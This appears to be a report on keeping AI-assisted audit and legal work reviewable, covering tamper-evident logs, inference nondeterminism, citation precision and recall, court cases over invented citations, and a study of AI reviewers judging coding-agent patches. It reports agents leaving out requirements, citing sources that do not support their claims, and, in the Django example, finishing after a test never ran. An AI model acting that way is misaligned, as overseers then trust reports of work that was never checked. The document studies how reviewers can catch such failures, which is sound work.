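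But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every code after the change. The chain ending in 617 is as consistent as the one ending in 656, so only someone who kept a copy of 656 can tell that something has changed. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain would reveal whether the log had been truncated, but this requires an outside copy of the latest code. They do suggest sending codes to an external timestamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people still have to trust a log's operator if the operator alone controls it.

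### Why running the prompt again may not help

If the firm kept the prompt and the minutes but lost the summary, it might run the tool again to recreate it. The new text may differ from the lost summary even at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes the software always take the most probable token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

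The cause is a combination of rounding and server traffic. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on that choice, so the texts diverge.

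The arrangement of a batch can affect more than the wording of an output. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 requests that required a model to call other software, and two of the calls changed when the arrangement changed.

Engineers have several ways to make the results repeatable:

- **Fix the order of addition.** With operations that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for work that took 26 seconds on standard software. The cost can be higher: *IsoMoE* (2026) reports a fall in throughput of up to 52% in one widely used system, and *CoRun* (2026) reports up to 74%.
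- **Fix the shape of the batch.** Qi and colleagues keep the protected request in the same position with the same amount of padding, whatever else is in the batch. In their tests, this gave identical outputs with less than half the delay of the fixed-order method. The guarantee covers only one deployment, with the same hardware, software and batch size.
- **Record the batch size.** Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from standard software on the same type of processor by keeping the software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size the same. Only the batch size normally varies during use, so the log needs just one extra number for each step of the computation.

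These findings don't fully agree on when a model's computation is repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab treats it as repeatable if the whole batch is the same, and Cankaya found exceptions only in some compressed models. But on one type of processor, Qi and colleagues got different texts when they repeated a single request with nothing else in the batch. The differences stopped when they switched off one software component. A firm that depends on repeatability therefore has to test its own set-up. Getting the same output after moving to new hardware is harder still. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gives identical results on three generations of processor, but only for one major part of the computation.

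An audit firm that rents its model from a supplier usually controls none of this, and it can't rerun a model that the supplier has withdrawn. Rerunning tool calls can also cause harm, for example by sending an email again. And no rerun will recreate the trainee's deletion or the auditor's reasons for accepting the summary. The inspector wants to know what text the auditor read in March, and a faithful copy shows this even if nobody can produce the text again.

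An exact rerun can check whether the record is accurate. If the log lists a certain model and inputs for the summary, and an exact rerun with them gives a different text, something in the log is wrong. Cankaya developed the method for this kind of check by an outsider who doesn't trust the owner of the computers. A matching rerun would confirm where the summary came from, but the summary would still omit the lawsuit.

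### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's

An audit trail that starts with the prompt can't show what the professional would have concluded without the tool. Huang and colleagues propose a protocol for accounting judgements that records this first. Suppose an accountant has to estimate how much of the money owed by a company's customers will never arrive (the figures are invented):

1. **Independent estimate.** Before seeing the model's answer, the accountant records an estimate of £400,000, the main evidence for it and a confidence of 70%. The software hides the model's output until this is done.
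2. **Model output.** The model proposes £250,000. It gives a reason and a source location for each claim, and lists missing information, open assumptions and anything that would change its answer.
3. **Verification.** The accountant rates their agreement from 1 to 7 and answers two questions: what evidence did one of them use that the other didn't, and where does their reasoning differ? The accountant notes that the model overlooked a customer's insolvency.
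4. **Documented conclusion.** The accountant settles on £380,000, explains why and signs. The record keeps all four stages, including the original £400,000.

If the accountant marks a claim as unsupported or contested, the record must show whether the accountant dealt with the problem, accepted the claim for a stated reason, or withheld a conclusion. Huang and colleagues give a made-up example of a loan portfolio in which 1,000,000 × 3% × 40% gives an expected loss of 12,000. The calculation is recorded as correct, but the professional conclusion is withheld because nobody has established that the assumptions are adequate.

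The protocol should make it easier for an audit partner to see whether the accountant simply moved to the model's figure. Nobody has tested it on working accountants, so whether it improves the final figure is unknown. An early estimate could also make the final figure worse if the accountant becomes attached to a wrong number. The record also can't show whether the accountant looked at another chatbot before typing the "independent" estimate.

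Huang and colleagues state that the record does not establish that the evidence was sufficient or that the logged content is true. In their tests, a program that checks the records gave the intended verdict on 33 invented examples, 31 of which contained deliberate faults such as a missing sign-off. But an extended version of the program accepted a record whose text asked for one accounting figure while its data fields consistently referred to another. A similar mix-up could happen with real accounts. In Barclays' 2024 annual report, £36 million is both an allowance for losses on one category of UK mortgages and, 16 pages later, the total of a different adjustment.

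### Does complete logging make work reviewable?

Even if a firm logs everything, it may not be possible to review the work later. Suppose the audit firm keeps all eight items in a hash chain and sends the latest code to an outside service every hour. This would solve some of the inspector's problems, but four would remain.

A hash chain preserves a false entry just as well as a true one, and it can't reveal an event that nobody logged. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail system has a record of the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record covering that email. Even if the agent's log is intact, the violation is detectable only because a separate system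 keeps the permissions. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask firms to name who writes each record behind a claim. For the minutes tool, the firm could compare the tool's log with the document system's list of the files it opened.

A log might show that the auditor opened the summary at 10:02 and accepted it at 10:03, but not what the auditor was thinking. The log can still be good evidence of a poor review, since nobody can check twenty citations in a minute. A long session is weaker evidence of a good review, because the auditor may have been doing something else. Written reasons help, but an auditor can type "agreed to minutes" without opening the minutes. Huang and colleagues warn that a fully completed checklist can conceal poor review.

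**Volume.** Ojewale and colleagues expect that continuous use could generate millions of records. Software can answer narrow questions by comparing fields, such as Kainan and Hershman's example of whether the model was on an approved list. Comparing fields can't establish whether the summary left out anything important. The threat to sue is in the complete log, which includes the 240 pages of minutes, but the inspector knows to look for it only because the customer has now sued.

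Board minutes given to an AI tool can contain takeover plans or details of an employee's illness, and a complete log creates another copy of them. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes a way to publish records of AI-assisted research without exposing an unpublished manuscript, by replacing prompts and responses with their hashes and removing the timestamps. If a firm did this with its minutes, someone who already had them could confirm that the tool used the same version. Anyone who had only the hashes couldn't search the text for mention of a lawsuit, but the missing timestamps would make it harder to reconstruct what happened when. Plain hashes also protect short entries poorly, because anyone who knows that a field contains either "accept" or "reject" can hash both words and see which one matches. The firm would do better to keep the full text in a restricted store and give an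 inspector access under a duty of confidentiality, although other outsiders would then have to rely on the inspector's findings.

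## Tracing statements to their sources

An auditor can search a log effectively only if they know what to look for. With traceability, the auditor can instead start from the summary, go straight from each sentence to the few lines of the minutes it was based on, and compare the two.

### From a summary to checkable statements

A firm can build this into its tool in five steps:

1. The software splits the minutes into passages of a few sentences each. If the passages are long, the auditor has to hunt for the relevant line. If they are very short, the board's approval of a loan can end up in one passage and the condition on it in the next.
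2. It gives each passage a stable identifier, such as Mar-14 for the fourteenth passage of the March minutes. Page numbers are a poor choice because they change when someone adds a cover sheet. If the company later corrects its minutes, the old version must keep its identifiers, so that a citation still leads to the words the model received.
3. It splits the summary into statements. "Sales rose by 8% and the company hired a finance director" contains two, and a passage may support only one of them.
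4. It requires the model to cite at least one passage for every statement that needs one.
5. Someone checks the citations. A simple program can confirm that Mar-14 exists, but a person or another model has to compare the passage with the statement.

Not every sentence needs a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train AI research agents, requires one for concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions. It exempts introductions, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations. The exemption for summaries can leave a new claim uncited if it is worded like a summary. An example is "Overall, the year was free of legal disputes", which is a new claim and, in this case, false.

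That sentence also has no single passage to cite, because a statement that something is absent depends on all of the minutes. The best support would be a record of what the tool searched for and where. Statements about calculations and actions need other kinds of links. "Borrowings rose by £6 million over the year" may not appear in the minutes, so the tool should point to the opening and closing figures and show the subtraction. The auditor needs the event log to check the statement "the tool processed all twelve meetings".

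### Four questions about a citation

Suppose a legal memo cites a judgment for the rule that tenants can withhold rent when their heating fails. A reviewer can ask four things about the citation:

- Does the source exist? Looking up the case name settles this in seconds.
- Does it support the statement? The judgment may be real but concern a broken lift, or the court may have mentioned the rule only to reject it. The reviewer has to read it to find out.
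- Is it a good source for this purpose? A higher court may have overturned the judgment, or it may come from another country. The reviewer needs to know the field.
- Is anything important missing? A later judgment may limit the rule to flats, and nothing in the memo leads the reviewer to it.

Confirming that a cited source exists does little to show that it supports the statement. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal publishers, often cite cases that don't stand for the principles claimed. Those citations would pass any check of whether the case exists.

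*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, date, court, stage of proceedings and status of the source. Similarly, a passage from draft board minutes can match the summary word for word and still be a bad source if the directors corrected it at their next meeting.

### Citation precision and citation recall

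Researchers usually score citations with two numbers:

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a citation

Here is a short summary of the minutes, with invented passages:

| Statement in the summary | Citation | What the passage contains | Does it support the statement? |
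|---|---|---|---|
| The board approved a £4 million loan. | Feb-07 | Approval of a £4 million loan | Yes |
| The board decided to close a factory. | May-11 | A discussion of closing the factory, with no decision | No |
| The company suffered a cyber attack in July. | None | – | No |
| Sales rose by 8% and the company hired a finance director. | Sep-03, Sep-09 | The sales figure; the appointment | Yes, together |
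| The bank warned the company about its loan terms. | Oct-04, Oct-15 | The warning; plans for the staff party | Yes, but only Oct-04 |

Four of the six citations support all or part of their statement, so precision is 67%. The citations fully support three of the five statements, so recall is 60%.

Recall and precision both depend on choices that a published score may not show. If the software splits the sentence about sales and the finance director in two, recall becomes 4/6, or 67%, although the summary hasn't changed. Precision also depends on how much support a passage must give. The precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* accepts a passage if it supports some key points of the statement. The passage about the factory would probably pass, since the board did discuss closing it, and precision would rise to 83%. An auditor who relied on that score could still record a closure that the board never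 agreed to.

### How often cited sources support the statements

The most detailed recent measurements are of AI research agents, which search the web and write reports with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. A program extracted each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

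For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. When Onweller and colleagues let the agents search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only checked whether the pages looked relevant would have missed the unsupported facts.

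These figures are probably somewhat harsh. The program assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. The judging model also marked uncertain cases as failures. Still, a reader who sees three sentences followed by one link has the same difficulty telling which sentences the link supports.

Other tests gave better results. In *ReportBench* (2025), 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI's Deep Research matched their sources, as did 73% of those from Google's equivalent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a range of 78% to 94% from another benchmark, but warns that such scores assume the cited pages exist. It estimates that 3% to 13% of the cited web addresses are fabricated.

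*ReportBench* also covers statements without a citation. When other models used the web to check those from OpenAI's tool, they found 96% to be correct. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a statement is false, but it makes the statement harder for a reviewer to check.

Legal research tools have a similar record. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial tools, including some that vendors had marketed as hallucination-free. Vendors have changed their models since then, but newer models don't seem to solve the problem by themselves. Demir cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall.

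Demir's experiment suggests that wrong citations persist partly because models often choose a description of a case even when none of the options is right. Each test item is a passage from a US judgment with the description of what a cited case decided left blank, and the model has to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer. Six text-generating models still chose one of the descriptions in 38% to 86% of those items.

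In the fourth step above, a model that must cite something for every statement may cite the nearest passage, so the tool should also let it report that it found no source. Checking answers against a second model also helps. Demir paired Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, and accepted an answer only if both agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

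### Invented citations in courts and government

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 1,398 cases in early May 2026, and Demir counted 2,203 on 19 October. In 933 of those 2,203 cases, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

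The database can't show how common these errors are, because it includes only those that a court noticed. It probably undercounts unsupportive citations more than invented ones, since an opposing lawyer can check that a case exists by searching for its name, but has to read the case to check that it supports the claim.

In the English case of *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey*, lawyers cited five fictitious cases and then described them as "minor citation errors". According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), the judge ordered the lawyers to pay wasted costs and ordered that their regulators be told. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reported that the High Court later considered starting contempt proceedings.

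A US federal appeals court went further in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), where it found over two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which the judges complain of non-existent cases and of real ones cited for propositions "that they did not even discuss, much less support". The court fined the two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees.

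Neither the first judge in *Ayinde* nor the court in *Whiting* established that AI had produced the false citations. The *Whiting* court didn't need to, because it held that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified, as LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) explains.

Repeating a review adds little if none of the rounds involves opening the source. In another American case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases didn't exist. After he filed more false citations, it entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

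Decision-makers have made the same mistake. Charlotin lists an arbitrator's award that a Québec court annulled in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

Invented references have also appeared in government documents. *Building an evidence layer for AI* (Cline, 2026), an article sponsored by a company that sells record-keeping software, describes a South African case from April 2026. The Department of Home Affairs suspended two senior officials after fictitious references, apparently AI-generated, were found in a white paper on citizenship and immigration. The department withdrew the reference list and began reviewing every policy document it had produced since November 2022. Withdrawing the list removed the false sources but left any statement that depended on them without a source.

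### Tracing the work of an agent

An AI agent's conclusions may depend on programs it writes and runs and files it edits, as well as on documents. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links an agent's claims to this work. The system copies the agent's messages, commands and results without changing them. A second AI agent then groups these records into units, such as a command and its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting the data or validating a result. The second agent also adds labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

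Suppose an agent reports that the manufacturing company borrowed £10 million over the year. A reviewer could follow a "supports" link from the claim back to a table of loans, then to the program that produced the table and the minutes it used. A "checked by" link would lead to any test of the total, and a missing link would suggest that the agent never ran one.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Its first program failed, and the graph linked the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the final report. In the other, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The function passed its tests, but the agent then added a safeguard and a further test because the function might mishandle missing points on the route. In its closing message, the agent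 mentioned one passing test run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

The links are the weak point because a language model draws them, and a "supports" link can be wrong like any other generated statement. Kim and colleagues treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records one click away. They did not measure how often the links are correct, or test whether the same session would produce the same graph twice or whether reviewers find more errors with the graph.

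Links also need to reach the original material, because when several agents pass work along, the last one may accurately cite another agent's notes that already contain a distortion. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looks for the agent that introduced the distortion by checking about 200 sentences from each agent in three open-source research systems.

### Building the links before the answer

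*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) describes a system that organizes its sources before the model answers. The system uses an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. In the ontology for company reports, a company has filings, a filing has pages and a page contains evidence. Given a question, the software identifies the company, the financial concept and the period, then follows links from these to relevant passages. It can't select evidence about a different company, and it records which links it accepted and rejected.

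One test question asked for Amazon's net income in 2019. An ordinary keyword search ranked a page from Nike's report first, just ahead of the correct Amazon page. Lunyakin's system found the correct page through the concept "net income". It also selected two passages from Amazon's 2017 figures, because the period affects a passage's score but doesn't have to match.

Lunyakin compared the system with keyword search on 145 questions about company reports, using the same small language model to write the answers. Lunyakin scored each citation by whether its identifier appears on the benchmark's list of correct sources. Precision P is the share of an answer's citations that are on the list, and recall R is the share of the list that the answer cites. Their combined score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

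| | Lunyakin's system | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Citation score (F1) | 0.515 | 0.463 |
| Correct answers, by strict automatic scoring | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Selected evidence about the wrong company | 0 of 426 items | 73 of 435 items |
| Selected evidence from the wrong period | 20.5% | 23.0% |

The system cited the right sources somewhat more often, but its answers were no more accurate. Under the strict scoring, many answers that a person would accept count as wrong. Another model scored the system's answers to a sample of 30 questions more flexibly and marked 30% of them correct. Even so, an answer with the right citation could easily be wrong.

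The advantage over keyword search may also have a simpler explanation, since a filter on the company's name might remove most of the wrong-company evidence. Lunyakin plans to test this. The task was easier than real work because the software searched 189 ready-made extracts instead of full reports. Lunyakin did not test whether the trace saves reviewers time or helps them catch errors, and acknowledges that its practical value depends on this.

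### Why tracing finds inventions more easily than omissions

The missing citation draws the auditor's attention to the invented cyber attack, but the omitted threat to sue has no sentence to trace.

Citation scores also fail to detect omissions. If the tool deletes the sentences about the cyber attack and the factory, along with the stray citation to the staff party, precision and recall both rise to 100%. Yet the summary still omits the lawsuit, and now omits the factory too. A one-sentence summary with one good citation would also score 100%. A firm that chooses its tools by these scores alone could therefore choose the one that omits the most.

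Measuring omissions requires a list of what belongs in the output. *ReportBench* compared the references in AI-generated academic surveys with lists of relevant ones. OpenAI's tool found 3.3% of the listed references and Google's found 3.6%, although most of their cited statements matched the sources. The tools cited about 10 and 32 works per report, while the averages imply lists of more than 100, so much of the shortfall comes from the length of the lists. A useful report may not need every reference, but the scores for supported statements did not show how much was missing.

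A reviewer looking for omissions has to work in the other direction, from the source to the output. Auditors already test sales both ways. They follow recorded sales back to delivery notes to find invented ones, and follow delivery notes forward to the accounts to find missing ones. For the minutes, the most reliable method is to read all 240 pages, note what matters, and only then compare the notes with the summary. Cheaper methods find less:

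- The auditor can read a random sample of pages. With 24 of the 240 pages, the chance of seeing a threat mentioned on only one page is 10%. If the tool has left out ten such matters on ten different pages, the chance of seeing at least one is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Sampling can expose a careless tool, but it will probably miss a single lawsuit.
- The auditor can make a list from other records, such as letters from the client's lawyers, the meeting agendas and last year's audit file, and look for each item in the summary. This finds the lawsuit if a lawyer wrote about it, but not a matter that appears only in the minutes.
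- The auditor can search the passages that the summary doesn't cite. Lunyakin's system could help with part of this, because it gives a reason for each link it rejected. But if a passage qualified and then narrowly missed the final selection, the system only counts it, and an important omission could easily be among those passages.

Software can help with the comparison. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) focuses on showing reviewers both omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony. But if a model compiles the list of facts that a summary should contain, it can miss the same threat to sue.

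## Which evidence a reviewer can rely on

An auditor who suspects that a summary is incomplete could ask the AI tool whether it left anything out, have a second model compare the summary with the minutes, or write to the client's lawyers. Auditors already have rules for deciding how much to rely on the evidence each of these would produce, although they wrote those rules for evidence from people and paper documents.

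### How auditors judge evidence

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, tells auditors to consider the relevance and reliability of information before they use it. Relevance is the connection between the information and the purpose of the test. The Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), uses a company's debts to its suppliers as an example. An auditor who suspects that the recorded debts are too high can test those debts. An auditor who suspects that they are too low has to look at unpaid invoices, later payments and suppliers' statements instead, because testing the recorded debts is irrelevant. Similarly, a reviewer can use the citations in a summary to check whether it invented something, but not whether it left something out.

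Reliability depends on where the information came from, what form it takes and how the auditor obtained it. IAASA lists five generalisations, which the right-hand column applies to the threatened lawsuit:

| Evidence is more reliable when | Example |
|---|---|
| It comes from an independent source outside the company | A letter from the customer's solicitors, compared with a director's account of the dispute |
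| It comes from inside the company, and the company's controls over it work | Minutes that the directors check and approve at the next meeting |
| The auditor obtains it directly | Reading the March minutes, instead of asking someone what they contain |
| It is a document | Minutes written in March, compared with a director's recollection in November |
| It is an original | The signed minutes, compared with a scan of them |

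All of these have exceptions. An outside source may know little about the subject, for example.

The rule that written evidence is more reliable than spoken evidence fits AI-generated text badly. Minutes are useful partly because someone wrote them at the time. A chatbot's answer to "Is this summary complete?" is also written, but the model generates it on request and may give a different answer if asked again. The answer is closer to what an auditor gets by questioning someone, a procedure called inquiry. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), inquiry can produce evidence of a misstatement, but inquiry alone does not ordinarily give enough evidence that there is no misstatement.

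The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standard, is revising it. In a summary of an early draft, Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB (2026), explains that information would become audit evidence only after the auditor applies audit procedures to it, including procedures to evaluate its relevance and reliability. An AI summary would therefore not be audit evidence until an auditor had applied these procedures to it. The draft also lists the attributes of reliability an auditor might need to consider: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and bias.

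The IAASB published its proposals on 5 August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December, according to its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final standards. These will contain few rules specific to AI, since the IAASB's approach in *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is to favour general principles over rules for particular technologies.

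### Testimony, organised evidence and grounded evidence

Guo and colleagues sort the evidence about an AI system's work into three kinds, which look like this for the board minutes:

- **Testimony** is the system's own account of its work, including summaries and stated reasoning. An example is a note from the tool that it has covered all twelve meetings.
- **Organised evidence** is material that someone has selected and arranged for the reviewer but not independently checked. An example is a list of passages that might mention legal disputes.
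- **Grounded evidence** comes from a check that someone ran independently of the system. An example is the result of comparing the tool's list of meetings with the company secretary's calendar.

Testimony includes the results of tests that a coding agent ran on its own work. The agent chose those tests, and until someone else runs them, the reviewer has only the agent's record of what happened.

This ranking concerns reliability, and grounded evidence can still be irrelevant. A correct recalculation of the company's total borrowings is grounded, but it doesn't help answer a question about a lawsuit. Guo and colleagues therefore ask whether a particular disputed question is "groundable", meaning that the reviewer has access to an independent check that can answer it.

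### An experiment on software patches

Guo and colleagues tested how much each kind of evidence helps AI reviewers judge software patches. They used the hidden official tests to determine whether each patch was acceptable.

The study covers 411 real traces, which are records of a coding agent working on a reported problem. A trace contains the agent's steps, the logs, the patch and sometimes a closing summary. The outcomes were as follows (a regression is a patch that breaks something that used to work):

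| Agent and task | Traces | Acceptable | Omission | Regression | No code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Python | 154 | 53 | 76 | 9 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 59 | 15 | 33 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, nine other languages | 78 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Python | 120 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Among the defective patches that changed any code, omissions outnumbered regressions 109 to 10. The agents mostly left out a condition, a check or part of a feature. Guo and colleagues also built 101 controlled cases, including 34 in which they deleted one essential piece from a correct patch.

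The reviewers were six AI models, all from an earlier generation or a smaller class than GPT-5.4. Each model judged each patch five times, and the majority decision counted. Guo and colleagues used 32 of the 154 GPT-5.4 traces (the design set) to choose how to present the evidence and kept the other 122 for the final test.

When reviewers saw only the patch, they accepted too many flawed submissions. The smallest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine patches with omissions in the design set, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27%. A patch shows only what the agent changed, so reviewers can't see in it a condition the agent left out. In another part of the study, Llama accepted 64 of 137 submissions in which the agent had changed no code.

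The full trace didn't solve the problem. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, caught 17% of omissions with it. The reviewer has many plausible steps to read and still has to work out what is missing.

Organised evidence made the reviewers more likely to reject any patch, whether defective or acceptable. The software listed each change, matched it to the task's requirements and added warnings about possible gaps. With this material, GPT-4.1 caught 10 of the 11 defective patches in the design set (91%) but also rejected 18 of the 21 acceptable ones (86%). A rejection was therefore almost no help in identifying defective patches, since 36% of the rejected patches were defective, compared with 34% of all the patches.

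The warnings caused this because many of them also apply to good work. For example, one correct patch for a PHP tool received a warning that it modified test files, which developers are supposed to do when they fix a bug.

A specific and correct hint is much more useful. For 15 of the controlled cases, Guo and colleagues took a correct patch and deleted one branch of its logic, leaving code that would still run. When they told the reviewers exactly what was missing, Llama's catch rate rose from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. But Guo and colleagues knew what was missing because they had removed it. With automatically generated evidence, reviewers caught only 27% of such omissions.

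The last condition added the official test results. Here is how the six reviewers compared on the 122 held-out traces. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), where known.

| Reviewer | Organised: catch | Organised: over-rejection | Official tests: catch | Official tests: over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
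| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (235) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Every reviewer rejected defective and acceptable patches at nearly the same rate when given organised evidence. Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures when given the official results, and the smallest model did better with those results than the largest models had done without them. Neither a bigger reviewer nor more votes had a comparable effect.

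These scores are less impressive than they look because the official test results given to the reviewer also determine which patches count as correct. A reviewer that copied those results would score 1.00 and 0.00. Guo and colleagues present this condition as an upper limit, since no developer has the hidden tests in practice. It shows that weak reviewers can usually use a decisive answer when given one, though one model still rejected almost half of the acceptable patches.

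### The Django patch under each kind of evidence

The Django patch described earlier, which should have limited a setting to True or False but still accepts the number 1, shows how this works in a single case. The agent added this condition:

`if self.rhs not in (True, False): raise ValueError`

Python treats 1 as equal to True, so it counts 1 as a member of the list. The "not in" condition is therefore false, and no error appears.

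Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same patch with different evidence:

1. With the patch alone, all five votes were to accept. The new condition looks right, and the agent had also added a test.
2. With the full trace, the majority decision was "uncertain".
3. With organised evidence, all five votes were to reject. One of the notes mentioned that this kind of comparison can behave surprisingly with 0 and 1, which is exactly the mistake. But with evidence of this kind, Llama also rejected 40 of the 53 acceptable patches in the GPT-5.4 Python set.
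4. With the official test result, all five votes were again to reject. With this evidence, Llama rejected none of the 53 acceptable patches.

The agent also wrote a test that calls the code with the number 1 and expects an error, which should have failed and exposed the mistake. The agent tried to run it, but the testing software found no tests to run, and the agent finished anyway. A reviewer who saw the test in the patch might have been reassured by it, although nobody had ever run it successfully. Running it would have given the reviewer grounded evidence instead of testimony.

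### Checks a developer could actually run

Guo and colleagues then built a review system that doesn't need the official tests. It works through four steps and stops as soon as one gives a decision:

1. If the agent changed no code, the system rejects the submission.
2. It analyses the program without running it, and rejects the patch if the patch itself introduced an error, such as a name that nothing defines.
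3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a test based on the reported problem and the patch. The system first runs the test on the original program, where it should fail because the required behaviour is missing. If it doesn't, the system discards it. A usable test then runs on the patched program, and the system rejects the patch if the test fails and accepts it if the test passes.
4. Llama 3.1 8B reviews whatever is left and may stay uncertain.

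On 121 of the held-out GPT-5.4 traces, the system caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. On the 59 Gemini traces, the figures were 80% and 67%. The rates for the GPT-5.4 traces correspond to these counts:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 defective patches | 68 | 15 | 6 |
| 32 acceptable patches | 21 | 4 | 7 |

The system accepted 19 patches, 15 of which were defective. It was wrong in 33% of its 108 decisions. Rejecting all 121 patches would have been wrong 26% of the time, though it would have been useless to the developer. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and don't recommend deploying the system.

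Most of the false rejections (19 of 21) came from the fourth step, where Llama had no decisive check. The generated tests were somewhat more reliable, but only when a patch failed. Of the patches that failed a usable test, 82% were defective. Only 30% of those that passed were acceptable, which is about the same share as among all held-out patches that changed any code, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable.

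An independent check isn't necessarily a good one. A generated test can check too little or too much. One test covered only one of several failures, so a patch that fixed only that failure passed. Another required behaviour that the original problem report didn't, and even the official correct patch failed it.

### Independent checks for professional prose

The study tested AI reviewers on software, so its rates don't transfer to auditors reviewing summaries of board minutes. Those summaries have no hidden test suite, and an experienced auditor may use organised evidence much better than Llama did. But the reason the warnings failed probably still applies. A warning that a summary cites only a quarter of the pages would also be true of most good summaries, so it can't help an auditor tell good ones from bad ones.

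Four kinds of check could help reviewers verify prose in some of the ways that tests help them verify code. Recalculation and external confirmation are standard audit procedures in ISA 500. A second derivation resembles reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure the client carried out.

| Check | How the auditor would do it | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
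| Recalculation | Add up the loans and compare the result with the total in the summary | A wrong total | A loan that is missing from the list |
| Source comparison | Open the cited passage and compare it with the statement | An invention or a distortion | Anything the summary doesn't mention |
| Second derivation | Have someone list the important matters in the minutes before seeing the summary | An omission | A matter that both overlooked |
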